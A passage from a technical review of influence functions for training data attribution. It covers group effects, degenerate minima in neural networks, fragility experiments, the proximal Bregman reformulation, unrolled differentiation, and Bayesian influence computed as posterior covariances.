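In many applications, the size of an effect matters less than which examples or groups have the largest effect. Rubinstein and Hopkins partly answer the question Koh and colleagues left open. If most examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every score by about the same number, so first-order influence gives the right order even when every prediction is too small.

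An exception in their experiments is a classifier that distinguishes cats from dogs. Groups selected in different ways had very different ratios of actual to predicted effect, and first-order influence often put them in the wrong order, but the rescaled predictions remained accurate.

Group size may also have contributed to the high correlations that Koh and colleagues found, because their largest groups were a hundred times the size of the smallest, and larger groups tend to have larger effects. Koh and colleagues reduced this problem by including small groups with both high and low average influence. But when Heo and colleagues compared groups of equal size made up of similar examples, first-order rankings were sometimes no better than chance.

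Some theory supports trusting the rankings for single examples. *Imperfect Influence, Preserved Rankings* (Tong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) analyses TRAK, a widely used method that reduces the computation needed to estimate influence. TRAK treats the model's output as linear in its parameters, compresses the gradients by random projection, and applies a leave-one-out formula that includes the leverage correction. In practice, its developers drop this correction because it makes little difference to the results.

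Tong and colleagues find that the linear approximation and the projection can each cause large errors and change the examples' exact ranking, while the leave-one-out formula adds little error. Strong and weak influences still differ greatly in size. For a model whose true parameter vector has length $B$, a training example's influence on the prediction for its own input is at least of order $B^2/n$. Its influence on an unrelated test prediction is at most of order $B/n$, apart from a small power of $n$. If $B$ is 100, the strong influence is about 100 times the weak one, so TRAK can distinguish them despite considerable errors. The analysis assumes a well-conditioned Hessian near the minimum, which excludes degenerate minima.

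It also covers only the removal of one example at a time, and the conclusion does not extend to groups. Suppose one example has an influence of 1 and a thousand others have an influence of 0.01 each. An error of 0.005 in every small influence does not affect which example ranks first. But if the errors all have the same sign, they change the predicted effect of removing the thousand examples from 10 to 5 or 15, even ignoring interactions between the examples.

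Another option is to learn the ranking of groups from retraining results. In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on 10,000 subsets of 1,000 examples and trained a text encoder to predict which subsets would lower the loss on a given test example. On four other data sets, the average correlation between the encoder's predictions and the retraining results was 0.26, compared with 0.18 for the best method based on influence functions.

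The encoder's score for a group is a weighted sum, with larger weights for the examples most relevant to the test example. Sun and colleagues argue that the higher-order group influence of Basu and colleagues also gives each example its own weight. The resemblance is limited, because an example's contribution in a second-order formula depends on how it interacts with the rest of the group, while the encoder's weights depend only on the examples' similarity to the test example. Two examples equally similar to the test example are therefore interchangeable in the encoder's score, even if one duplicates the other.

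## 2009 onward: degenerate minima, where the expansion can fail to exist

All the corrections for groups rely on an inverse Hessian, which does not exist at a degenerate minimum. The consequences depend on why the loss is flat. The fitted parameters may have no derivative with respect to the data weights, which leaves no first-order term for later terms to improve. In other cases, the parameters are not uniquely determined, but the model's predictions still change smoothly with the weights.

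### Singular models and neural networks

Sumio Watanabe set out his general theory of such minima, singular learning theory, in *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory* (2009). It covers singular models, in which different parameters can give the same predictions or the Fisher information matrix is not invertible everywhere. One of its central quantities, the learning coefficient, measures how flat a minimum is. Near a minimum, the volume of parameters whose loss is within $h$ of the lowest value shrinks like $h$ raised to the power of the learning coefficient as $h$ goes to zero, up to logarithmic factors. For a regular model with $d$ parameters the coefficient is $d/2$, and for a singular model it can be smaller.

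For example, the loss $t^2/2$ is within $10^{-8}$ of its minimum for $t$ up to 0.00014, while $t^4/4$ is that close for $t$ up to 0.014. Their learning coefficients are 1/2 and 1/4, respectively.

Neural networks are singular by construction. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU unit by any positive factor and dividing the weights out of it by the same factor leaves the network's output unchanged, so the training loss is flat along that path. A penalty on large weights removes this freedom but not all others. For example, rotating the query and key weights together in a standard attention layer changes neither the output nor the penalty.

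Having more parameters than examples creates many more flat directions. If a network with a million parameters and a single output fits 50,000 examples perfectly under squared loss, its Hessian has rank at most 50,000, and so at least 950,000 zero eigenvalues.

Measurements are consistent with this, although they cannot distinguish an exact zero from a tiny value. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, cite measurements from 2019 in which most Hessian eigenvalues clustered near zero. In their own image classifier, the most negative eigenvalue was about $-5$, so training had not stopped at a minimum. Damping would have to exceed about 5 to make every eigenvalue positive, but their regularization was around 0.0001. *Steering by Influence* (2026) concludes that the classical formula is undefined for such networks.

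### A minimum with no first derivative

Suppose the training loss near its minimum is $t^4/4$, and that lowering one example's weight tilts it by $-\epsilon t$. The new minimum satisfies $t^3 = \epsilon$, so

$$t = \epsilon^{1/3}, \qquad \frac{dt}{d\epsilon} = \tfrac13\,\epsilon^{-2/3}.$$

The derivative is infinite at $\epsilon = 0$, so no Taylor series in $\epsilon$ exists. A tilt of 0.001 moves the minimum by 0.1, and a tilt a thousand times smaller still moves it by 0.01. The response can instead be expanded in fractional powers of $\epsilon$, as with the median where the density is zero.

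This can happen with perfectly smooth losses. Take 1,000 observations at $-1$ and 1,000 at 1, and estimate their centre $\theta$ with the loss $\log(1+(\theta-x)^2)$, which limits the effect of extreme values. The total loss, divided by 1,000, is

$$\log(1+(\theta-1)^2) + \log(1+(\theta+1)^2) = \log(4+\theta^4) \approx \log 4 + \frac{\theta^4}{4}.$$

The loss has a single minimum at zero. Deleting one observation at $-1$ adds about $-0.001\,\theta$ to the loss, which moves the estimated centre by 0.1. The same deletion would move the sample mean by only 0.0005.

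### Damping chooses the answer

With damping, the first-order prediction for the quartic loss is finite. It equals $\epsilon/\lambda$ because the Hessian is zero. For a tilt of 0.001, the true shift is 0.1, but the prediction is 0.01 with a damping of 0.1 and 1 with a damping of 0.001.

Higher-order terms do not repair this. With damping, the loss becomes $t^4/4 + \lambda t^2/2 - \epsilon t$, which has an ordinary minimum and an ordinary series:

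$$t = \frac{\epsilon}{\lambda} - \frac{\epsilon^3}{\lambda^4} + \cdots$$

The second-order term is zero by symmetry. For $\epsilon = 0.001$, the series gives these values:

| Damping | Minimum of the damped loss | First-order prediction | With the next nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00999 | 0.01 | 0.00999 |
| 0.01 | 0.068 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.097 | 1 | $-999$ |

With strong damping, the series converges quickly, but to the minimum of the damped loss, where the shift is a tenth of the true one. With weak damping, the damped loss has nearly the right minimum, but the series diverges. A damping of 0.01 gives the correct first-order prediction for this tilt, although the series still diverges. For a tilt of $10^{-6}$, the same damping predicts a shift of 0.0001, but the true shift is 0.01. The damping that makes the first-order prediction correct is $\epsilon^{2/3}$, so choosing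 it requires knowing how the loss flattens out.

### A valley in which predictions respond smoothly

The earlier network, which multiplies its input by two weights, $a$ and $b$, has the loss $(ab-1)^2$. Every point on the curve $ab = 1$ is a minimum. At $a=b=1$ the Hessian has eigenvalues 4 and 0.

Suppose a change in the data adds $-\epsilon\,ab$ to the loss. The new minima all satisfy $ab = 1+\epsilon/2$. This doesn't determine the individual weights, but their product, which is the network's prediction, has a well-defined derivative of 1/2 with respect to $\epsilon$. The first-order formula gives this derivative if we replace the inverse Hessian with the pseudoinverse, which inverts the Hessian only along directions with nonzero curvature.

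Damping has little effect on the prediction here. For $\epsilon = 0.1$, the true change in the product is 0.05. The damped first-order prediction is 0.0488 with a damping of 0.1 and 0.04999 with a damping of 0.001.

The true response of the product is exactly linear in $\epsilon$, so its second-order term is zero. This zero is the sum of $+\epsilon^2/16$ from the curvature of the product as a function of the weights and $-\epsilon^2/16$ from the second-order movement of the weights. A prediction that includes only one of these parts is worse than the first-order prediction. Keeping both but dropping the third derivatives of the loss, as the group formula of Basu, You and Feizi does, gives $+3\epsilon^2/16$ instead of zero.

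The smooth response depends on the target. If the target is the weight $a$ alone, its change depends on where training started. From $a=b=1$, the shortest move to the new valley raises $a$ by about $\epsilon/4$, but from $a=2$, $b=0.5$ it raises $a$ by only about $\epsilon/17$. Test predictions in a large network can also depend on where training started, because moving along a flat direction may change predictions on new inputs even when it leaves every training prediction unchanged.

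The outcome also depends on the example. Adding $\epsilon(a^2+b^2)$ to the loss favours small weights, so the only positive minimum is at $a = b = \sqrt{1-\epsilon}$. A network that started at $a=2$, $b=0.5$ must therefore move along the valley until $a$ is about 1, however small $\epsilon$ is. This is a jump in $a$, even though the product $ab$ changes smoothly from 1 to $1-\epsilon$.

The damped formula can also fail where valleys of minima cross. The minima of $(ab)^2$ are the two lines $a=0$ and $b=0$, which meet at the origin. Adding $-\epsilon\,ab$ moves the product $ab$ at the minimum smoothly from 0 to $\epsilon/2$, so its derivative with respect to $\epsilon$ is $1/2$. But at the origin the gradient of $ab$ and the Hessian of $(ab)^2$ are both zero, so the formula predicts no change for any damping.

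| Loss at the old minimum | Change to the loss | Parameters | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $t^4/4$ | $-\epsilon t$ | move by $\epsilon^{1/3}$ | $t$ has no derivative |
| $(ab-1)^2$ | $-\epsilon ab$ | not unique | $ab$ is smooth, and the formula is correct |
| $(ab-1)^2$ | $+\epsilon(a^2+b^2)$ | can jump | $ab$ is smooth |
| $(ab)^2$ at the origin | $-\epsilon ab$ | not unique | $ab$ is smooth, but the formula gives zero |

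A degeneracy is therefore harmless if the reweighted examples' losses and the target are constant along the set of minima, and the loss has strictly positive curvature in every direction across that set. Exact symmetries of a network usually satisfy the first requirement because they leave all its predictions unchanged.

The learning coefficient does not determine which case applies. It is 1/2 for both the valley and the loss $a^4+b^4$, but tilting the second loss moves its minimum in proportion to the cube root of the tilt's size.

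If the loss is strictly convex in the network's output, moving along any flat direction of the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves every training output unchanged to first order. The loss on a training example therefore has no slope along such a direction, and the damped formula for that example approaches a finite limit as the damping shrinks to zero. However, the true Hessian can be flat where the Gauss–Newton matrix is not, because negative curvature in the network's output can cancel the positive curvature of the loss. The formula then returns a finite number even though the derivative is infinite. The experiments below do not determine how often this happens in trained networks.

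### The evidence for fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the first-order formula on networks of increasing size. They began with a network with one hidden layer of five units, trained on measurements of iris flowers. It was small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, which ruled out a poor solver as a source of error. With a penalty on large weights, the rank correlation between predicted and retrained effects was 0.97. Without the penalty, the Hessian was singular, and the correlation was 0.508 after they added damping of 0.001. The formula's error in predicting how far the parameters moved was also much larger without the penalty.

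Nearly flat directions would cause this, although the penalty changes the trained network as well as its Hessian. Widening a network from 8 to 50 units also lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and deeper networks had lower correlations than shallow ones.

The next table gives rank correlations for larger image classifiers. In each case Basu and colleagues chose the test image with the highest loss and retrained without each of the 40 training images that had the most influence on it.

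| Network | MNIST, with penalty | MNIST, without | CIFAR-10, with penalty | CIFAR-10, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| ResNet18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

With 40 images, a correlation between unrelated rankings has a standard error of about 0.16, so several of these values are hard to distinguish from zero. The penalty helped every network on MNIST, but two networks did better without it on CIFAR-10, so flat directions cannot be the whole explanation.

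Basu and colleagues partly attribute the errors in deep networks to increasing curvature, since the largest Hessian eigenvalue grew with depth. Dividing by a large eigenvalue gives a small change in the parameters, so a large eigenvalue alone is not a problem for the formula. It would cause errors if the curvature also changed quickly as the parameters moved, meaning that the third derivatives were large.

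Their last experiment casts doubt on the retraining results. For a ResNet50 trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, correlations were below 0.15 for both test images. When they trained the model for two more epochs without removing any image, the loss on one of these test images fell by 0.679. Removing one image in 1.2 million is unlikely to change the loss nearly that much. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) re-examined the fragility experiments, including the metrics and procedures used to validate influence functions.

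### A different question, with a regular answer

For Bae, Ng and colleagues, the poor match with retraining meant that influence functions answer a different question. They defined that question by an objective for which the current parameters $\hat\theta$ are optimal even if training stopped early:

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n D_i(\theta,\hat\theta) \;-\; \epsilon\,\ell_k(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2.$$

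Here $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, the gap between the loss at the new output and a straight-line extrapolation of the loss from the old output. For squared error or cross-entropy, minimising the divergence amounts to training with the network's own current predictions as the labels. Example $k$ pushes the parameters away from $\hat\theta$, while the divergence and the damping penalty limit how far they move. Bae and colleagues call the resulting minimiser, as a function of $\epsilon$, the proximal Bregman response function.

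At the current parameters, the divergence has zero slope with respect to the outputs, so the curvature of the network's outputs contributes nothing to the Hessian, which is exactly the damped Gauss–Newton matrix. This matrix is invertible, so the new objective meets the regularity conditions near $\hat\theta$ if the network and its loss are smooth enough. Its expansion also has higher-order terms, but they describe the penalised response, not retraining. Similarly, the damped series in the quartic example converged to the minimum of the damped loss.

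The reformulation is now widely used. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts it because there is no unique response to predict when the Hessian is singular. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents it as the remedy for the original formula's poor performance in practice.

To find the source of the mismatch, Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random training examples one at a time and measured each of the five parts of the gap as a distance between network outputs. Some of their averages follow.

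| Network and data | Old or random start | Damping penalty | Extra training | Linearization | Solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, clothing images | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

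Higher-order terms could reduce only the linearization error, which was 0.001 or less for every network except the transformer. For the transformer, it was about 5, while the three largest gaps were between 31 and 62. Even a perfect higher-order series would therefore have removed very little of the mismatch.

These figures include the damping penalty and come from deleting one example at a time, so they do not show that the later terms of an undamped expansion are small. When Bae and colleagues instead removed between 10% and 90% of a small network's training data, the linearization error rose sharply, as expected from the results for groups.

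The predictions tracked the new objective closely. For a small network on MNIST, predicted changes in test loss correlated at 0.98 with the proximal Bregman response, 0.22 with retraining from the old parameters, and $-0.55$ with retraining from a random start. For ResNet-20, the three correlations were 0.81, 0.02 and 0.09.

Another experiment supports their account of unfinished training. They continued training in two runs, one with the full data and one without the example, and took the difference, which cancels the effect of training for longer. The correlation with influence estimates rose from 0.44 to 0.92 on an energy-use data set and from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST.

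The two groups disagree about how much the starting point of retraining matters. Basu and colleagues found that retraining from the old parameters gave nearly the same result as retraining from scratch, but in the table the difference between the two is among the largest gaps. The difference should be large if the loss has many minima, because retraining from different starting points can then end at different places in the same valley.

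Whether the new question is useful depends on the application. Bae and colleagues randomly changed 10% of the labels in a set of digit images, then ranked each image by its influence on its own loss, computed from the proximal Bregman response. The top 20% of images contained more than 80% of the wrong labels. Predicting how a model trained without certain data would have behaved still requires knowing the effect of retraining.

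### Five assumptions and the length of retraining

Schioppa and colleagues examine five assumptions behind influence methods:

- The loss is convex, so each set of weights has a single minimum.
- The Hessian is not degenerate.
- The path of training can be ignored.
- The effects of individual training steps can simply be added up.
- The final parameters can be expanded to first order in the change.

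The expansion doesn't require convexity, because the implicit function theorem needs only an invertible Hessian. The theorem's guarantee is still local, so retraining might reach a different solution.

Their remedy for a singular Hessian is to hold the parameters fixed along the flat directions and apply the theorem to the rest. This gives the right answer for the valley $(ab-1)^2$ when the example's loss depends only on $ab$. For the quartic loss, it holds the only parameter fixed and so predicts no shift, although the true shift is 0.1.

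The assumption about adding up steps comes from TracIn, which sums the dot products of training and test gradients over the course of training. Schioppa and colleagues show that this sum omits a first-order term, because changing one step also changes the gradients at every later step.

They consider the last assumption the real limit on influence functions. Their bound on the distance between the original run and the reweighted run grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. To test whether the bound is too pessimistic, they continued training the language model BERT and a ResNet with extra weight on 16 examples and everything else unchanged, including the order of the batches. The distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

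The predictions accordingly became less accurate as training continued. The researchers reduced the weight of each of 32 training examples, continued training, and compared the predicted and actual changes in loss on 16 test examples. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps and then dropped to around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. They conclude that influence functions can predict the effect of a limited amount of fine-tuning but not of full retraining.

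This seems to conflict with the tiny linearization errors that Bae and colleagues measured. But they used the proximal Bregman objective, whose penalty stops the parameters from drifting away, whereas Schioppa and colleagues let the parameters drift.

For a fixed number of steps, the final parameters are still a smooth function of the weights if the loss is smooth, so the derivative exists. However, the range over which it is useful shrinks as training continues. Suppose the loss is $-x^2/2 + x^4/4$, which has a ridge between two valleys, and a run starts a distance $\epsilon$ from the top of the ridge. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a total learning rate of 10, the run ends close to 1, at the bottom of a valley. The first-order prediction is 22, and adding the next nonzero term gives about $-5{,}300$. As with weak damping, higher-order terms make the forecast worse because the change is far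 outside the range where the series converges.

### Differentiating the training run

Unrolling, an alternative to differentiating the condition for a minimum, differentiates the training procedure itself. Each update of gradient descent is an ordinary function of the current parameters and the data weights, so the chain rule gives the sensitivity of the final parameters without assuming that they are a minimum, let alone the only one. If $r_t$ is the sensitivity to reducing the weight of example $k$ after $t$ steps, then for full-batch training with learning rate $\eta$

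$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \frac{\eta}{n}\,g_{k,t},$$

where $H_t$ and $g_{k,t}$ are the Hessian and the example's gradient at step $t$.

In its standard form, unrolling stores every step of training. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, report that the largest model to which anyone had applied it exactly had 300,000 parameters. Their approximation, SOURCE, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. After $K$ steps at learning rate $\eta$, a direction with curvature $\sigma$ contributes the factor

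$$\frac{1-e^{-\eta K\sigma}}{\sigma}.$$

This factor is close to $1/\sigma$ in steep directions, as in the influence function, and approaches the finite value $\eta K$ in flat ones. It behaves much like $1/(\sigma+\lambda)$ with $\lambda = 1/(\eta K)$, so the length of training determines the damping, which researchers otherwise tune by hand.

For the quartic loss this makes the damping meaningful. Start at the old minimum, tilt the loss by 0.001, and run gradient descent with very small steps:

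| Learning rate × steps | True position | First-order prediction | With the next nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 0.082 | 0.100 | 0.075 |
| 1,000 | 0.100 | 1.000 | $-249$ |

A damping of 0.1 corresponds to the first row. The resulting prediction of 0.01 matches where a short training run would end, although it misses the new minimum. The derivative becomes infinite only in the limit of infinite training time.

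SOURCE estimates curvature with EK-FAC. Bae and colleagues used six checkpoints in their experiments, which takes about six times the computation of influence functions with EK-FAC. On models with 560,000 to 120 million parameters, SOURCE predicted the effect of retraining without groups of examples better than existing methods, especially for models that had not converged or had been trained in several stages. Unlike the ordinary formula, it can also treat an example differently depending on the stage at which the model saw it.

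SOURCE and the unrolling that Wang and colleagues describe are both first-order expansions in the data weights, so neither recovers higher-order terms. Differentiating the training run a second time would give a second-order term, including the effect of changing Hessians along the path. The table shows that such a term can improve the estimate after moderate training but make it much worse after long training.

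### Influence functions without a unique minimum

Two training runs on the same data give different models, so *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) studies how removing an example changes the distribution of trained models rather than any single model. In one demonstration, deleting an example barely changes the average prediction but makes predictions vary much more between runs.

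They prove that, as training continues, the unrolled sensitivity approaches the influence function with a pseudoinverse, plus an unknown component along the flat directions. The theorem allows many minima and does not assume convexity. Three of its conditions correspond closely to the examples above:

- The example's gradient has no component along the flat directions of the Hessian. The quartic loss violates this, and the unrolled sensitivity grows forever. The valley satisfies it if the example's loss depends only on $ab$.
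- The nonzero eigenvalues stay above a fixed positive value over the whole set of minima. This excludes the crossing at the origin of $(ab)^2$, because the curvature at the point $(a,0)$ is $2a^2$, which shrinks to zero as $a$ does.
- Gradient descent with very small steps converges to a minimum fast enough. For the quartic loss it slows down too much as the slope vanishes.

The influence function leaves out the component along the flat directions, which depends on the training history. The omission matters only if the target changes along those directions. In a test on concrete-strength data, the target's gradient had almost no component along them, and the correlation between unrolled and influence-function predictions reached about 90% late in training.

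The distributional view suggests another explanation for the fragility results. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that deleting one example shifts the distribution by much less than the ordinary variation between runs, so even an accurate method should correlate poorly with a single retrained model. This fits the ImageNet experiment, where two extra epochs changed a test loss by more than any one image plausibly could. But it cannot explain the weak results for the small iris network, because full-batch training from fixed parameters involves almost no randomness.

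A second theorem models the trained parameters as a Boltzmann distribution, which gives low-loss parameters more probability, and lets its temperature fall to zero. In that limit, influence functions give the small shift of the old distribution that brings it closest to the distribution for the reweighted loss. The listed conditions allow the quartic loss, for which this claim is false. The pseudoinverse of a zero Hessian is zero, so the formula predicts no shift, but any small step in the direction of the tilt lowers the loss. For the claim to hold, the loss must also curve upward in every direction that leaves the set of minima.

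Both theorems justify the first-order term in settings where the classical derivation fails, but neither gives a second-order term. Taking the zero-temperature limit makes the derivative infinite again for the quartic loss. At any positive temperature, the distribution has some width and its average responds smoothly to the tilt. The Bayesian influence function relies on this smooth response.

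## 2017 onward: replacing the fitted point by an average over nearby parameters

The Bayesian influence function, the derivative of a posterior average with respect to a data weight, equals a negative covariance. Computing it therefore doesn't require inverting a Hessian, and it can be finite where the ordinary influence function is infinite. The method comes from Bayesian statistics, and researchers have recently adapted it to individual trained networks.

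### The derivative of an average is a covariance

The posterior gives more probability to parameters with a lower total loss:

$$p_w(\theta) \;\propto\; \varphi(\theta)\,\exp\Big(-\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,\ell_i(\theta)\Big).$$

Here $\varphi$ is the prior, which describes how plausible each parameter value is before seeing the data. The posterior average of a target function $f$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_w[f] = \frac{\int f(\theta)\,\varphi(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i w_i\ell_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}{\int \varphi(\theta)\,e^{-\sum_i w_i\ell_i(\theta)}\,d\theta}.$$

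Differentiating the numerator with respect to $w_i$ brings down a factor of $-\ell_i$ and contributes $-\mathbb{E}[f\ell_i]$. Differentiating the denominator contributes $+\mathbb{E}[f]\,\mathbb{E}[\ell_i]$. With all weights equal to 1, the sum is

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}_w[f]}{\partial w_i} = -\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_i).$$

Raising the weight of example $i$ moves probability towards parameters where that example's loss is low. If the target also tends to be low there, its average falls.

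The derivation swaps a derivative and an integral, which is valid if fixed integrable functions bound the integrands for all nearby weights. It doesn't require a unique minimum, an invertible Hessian or even a loss that is smooth in the parameters. The covariance can therefore reflect a kink that doesn't affect the derivatives at the minimum, if the posterior is wide enough to reach it.

Giordano, Broderick and Jordan (2017), in *Covariances, Robustness, and Variational Bayes*, prove the result for any smooth change to the logarithm of the posterior and cite versions of it going back to 1986. They use it in reverse, calculating covariances from derivatives of averages, because their fast approximation gives accurate averages but poor covariances.

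Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *The Bayesian Infinitesimal Jackknife for Variance*, applied the result to data weights to estimate how much a posterior average would vary if the data were sampled again. The covariances can be computed from one set of draws from the original posterior, whereas the bootstrap requires a new posterior for every resampled data set. Statisticians still use this shortcut, for instance in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (2026).

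### The quartic loss again

Suppose the total loss is $nt^4/4$ and the prior is flat. The posterior is then proportional to $\exp(-nt^4/4)$, and its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}(t) = \frac{2}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\Gamma(3/4)}{\Gamma(1/4)} \approx 0.68\,n^{-1/2},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. For the regular loss $nt^2/2$, the variance would be $1/n$.

If one example's loss is $t$ plus a constant, its Bayesian influence on the average of $t$ is $-\mathrm{Var}(t)$. This is finite for every $n$, whereas the classical formula divides by a zero Hessian. Removing the example adds $-t$ to the total loss, and removing $m$ such examples adds $-mt$. With $n = 1{,}000$, the shifts are:

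| Examples removed | Minimum | Posterior average | Predicted by Bayesian influence | With the next nonzero term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.0213 | 0.0214 | 0.0213 |
| 10 | 0.215 | 0.172 | 0.214 | 0.152 |
| 100 | 0.464 | 0.461 | 2.14 | $-59.7$ |

For a single example, the prediction is almost exact for the posterior average, but this average moves only about a fifth as far as the minimum. The posterior has a standard deviation of 0.146, so a small tilt barely changes it. For 100 examples, the average follows the minimum, but the linear prediction is almost five times too large, and adding the next term makes it far worse. The close match with the minimum for ten examples is a coincidence.

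### The expansion for regular models

The earlier expansion for regular models assumes enough data for the posterior to be narrow and nearly Gaussian. Kreer and colleagues derive it by expanding the target and the example's loss around the minimum and averaging over that Gaussian. The linear parts give the classical influence, which is of size $1/n$. The quadratic parts give the trace term, $-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{tr}(\nabla^2 f\,H_\Sigma^{-1}\,\nabla^2\ell_i\,H_\Sigma^{-1})$, which is of size $1/n^2$. Here $H_\Sigma = nH$ is the Hessian of the summed loss.

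The correction at that size includes the trace and two other terms that contribute as much: the slope of the target times the third derivative of the example's loss, and the slope of the loss times the third derivative of the target. Kreer and colleagues leave the other two in the unnamed remainder of their series.

The posterior's departure from a Gaussian matters just as much. Giordano and Broderick prove that the third derivative of the log-likelihood shifts a posterior average by an amount of size $1/n$, the same size as the shift from the curvature of the averaged function. For a single parameter and a flat prior, let $S$, $T$ and $Q$ be the second, third and fourth derivatives of the summed loss. The covariance up to size $1/n^2$ is

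$$\frac{f'\ell_i'}{S} + \frac{f''\ell_i'' + f'\ell_i''' + f'''\ell_i'}{2S^2} - \frac{T\,(f'\ell_i''+f''\ell_i')}{S^3} + f'\ell_i'\left(\frac{T^2}{S^4} - \frac{Q}{2S^3}\right).$$

Since $S$, $T$ and $Q$ all grow in proportion to $n$, every term after the first is of size $1/n^2$.

In the earlier count example, ten counts average 2, one of them is 11, and $\theta$ is the logarithm of the rate. With a flat prior on $\theta$, the exact Bayesian influence of the 11 on the average of $\theta$ is 0.464, and the classical influence is 0.450. The target is $\theta$ itself, which has no curvature, so the trace is zero and all of the difference comes from the other corrections.

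### The second-order term is a third cumulant

None of these corrections is a higher-order term in the data weights. To get the second-order term, one has to differentiate the covariance again. Iba (2023), in *W-Kernel and Its Principal Space for Frequentist Evaluation of Bayesian Estimators*, gives the result as a third cumulant, the average product of three deviations from the mean:

$$\frac{\partial^2\,\mathbb{E}_w[f]}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j} = \mathcal{K}(f,\ell_i,\ell_j) = \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)(\ell_i-\bar\ell_i)(\ell_j-\bar\ell_j)\big],$$

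where bars denote posterior averages. For a group whose losses add up to $\ell_G$, the predicted effect of removal is therefore

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f,\ell_G) + \tfrac12\,\mathcal{K}(f,\ell_G,\ell_G).$$

The Bayesian influence function provides only the covariance. In the count example, deleting the count of 11 lowers the posterior average of $\theta$ by 0.725. The covariance predicts a drop of 0.464, or 64% of the true change, and adding the third cumulant gives 0.618, or 85%. The corresponding terms of the classical series recover 65% and 86% of the change in the fitted value, so averaging over the posterior does almost nothing to correct the error of a linear prediction in this example.

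The third cumulant requires no further derivatives or new draws, but it is harder to estimate accurately. With 400 independent draws in the count example, the relative sampling error would be about 7% for the covariance and more than 33% for the third cumulant.

Iba (2024), in *Bias correction of posterior means using MCMC outputs*, uses these cumulants to estimate bias, much as Jaeckel used second derivatives. The estimate adds half the sum of $\mathcal{K}(f,\ell_i,\ell_i)$ to the sum of the covariances, which accounts for effects such as the prior's influence. In simulations with 30 observations from a Weibull distribution, a common model for lifetimes, the covariances explained most of the bias in the scale parameter, and the third cumulants most of the bias in the shape parameter. For logistic regression with 60 coefficients, the correction worked with 600 observations but failed with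 300, where most of the error seemed to come from the covariances.

The second-order term can also remain important however much data there is. Giordano and Broderick consider models with a separate parameter for each group of observations, in which new data bring new groups. The data never determine the group parameters precisely, and the third cumulants are about $n$ times larger than in a model with a fixed number of parameters. They conclude that first-order standard errors are generally wrong for such models even in the limit of infinite data, although the error may be small if the data determine each group's parameter fairly well. Their analysis doesn't cover neural networks, which also have flat directions that the data leave undetermined.

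### Sampling around one trained network

The full posterior of a neural network covers far more than the neighbourhood of one trained model. Kreer and colleagues therefore replace the prior with a Gaussian centred on the trained parameters $\hat\theta$:

$$p(\theta) \;\propto\; \exp\Big(-\beta\sum_{i=1}^n\ell_i(\theta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert\theta-\hat\theta\rVert^2\Big).$$

The localization strength $\gamma$ keeps the samples near the trained network, and the inverse temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the losses matter. To draw samples, they use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added noise:

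1. Start at the trained parameters.
2. Record the loss on every training example and the value of every target.
3. Estimate the average gradient $\bar g$ from a random batch, and update $\theta$ to $\theta - \frac{\epsilon}{2}\big(n\beta\,\bar g + \gamma(\theta-\hat\theta)\big)$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\epsilon$.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, run several such chains, and compute the covariances between the recorded values.

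Recording the losses takes only forward passes, so the method works with any differentiable architecture, while EK-FAC covers only linear and convolutional layers. It also gives the influence of every training token on every target token without extra computation. But each draw requires a pass over all the examples and targets of interest.

The quantity the method measures depends on $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Near a regular minimum, its leading term is the classical formula with a damping of $\gamma/(n\beta)$. For their main retraining test, Kreer and colleagues set $n\beta = 200$ and $\gamma = 10{,}000$, which gives a damping of 50, while the EK-FAC baseline used a damping of $10^{-8}$. In the quartic example, with $\beta = 1$, the predicted shift from removing one example is 0.021 without localization, 0.019 with $\gamma = 10$ and 0.001 with $\gamma = 1{,}000$.

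Finite steps and random batches can also bias the samples, and the usual convergence guarantees may not hold for singular models. The main test used 400 draws. Even if these were independent, two unrelated losses would show a chance correlation of about 0.05, and successive draws in a chain are not independent.

### Retraining tests and timings

For that test, Kreer and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 with about 2 million parameters on the CIFAR-10 photographs. They trained 100 models on random subsets of 10% to 70% of the images under study and predicted the losses on 10,000 test images. They repeated the whole procedure with five random seeds.

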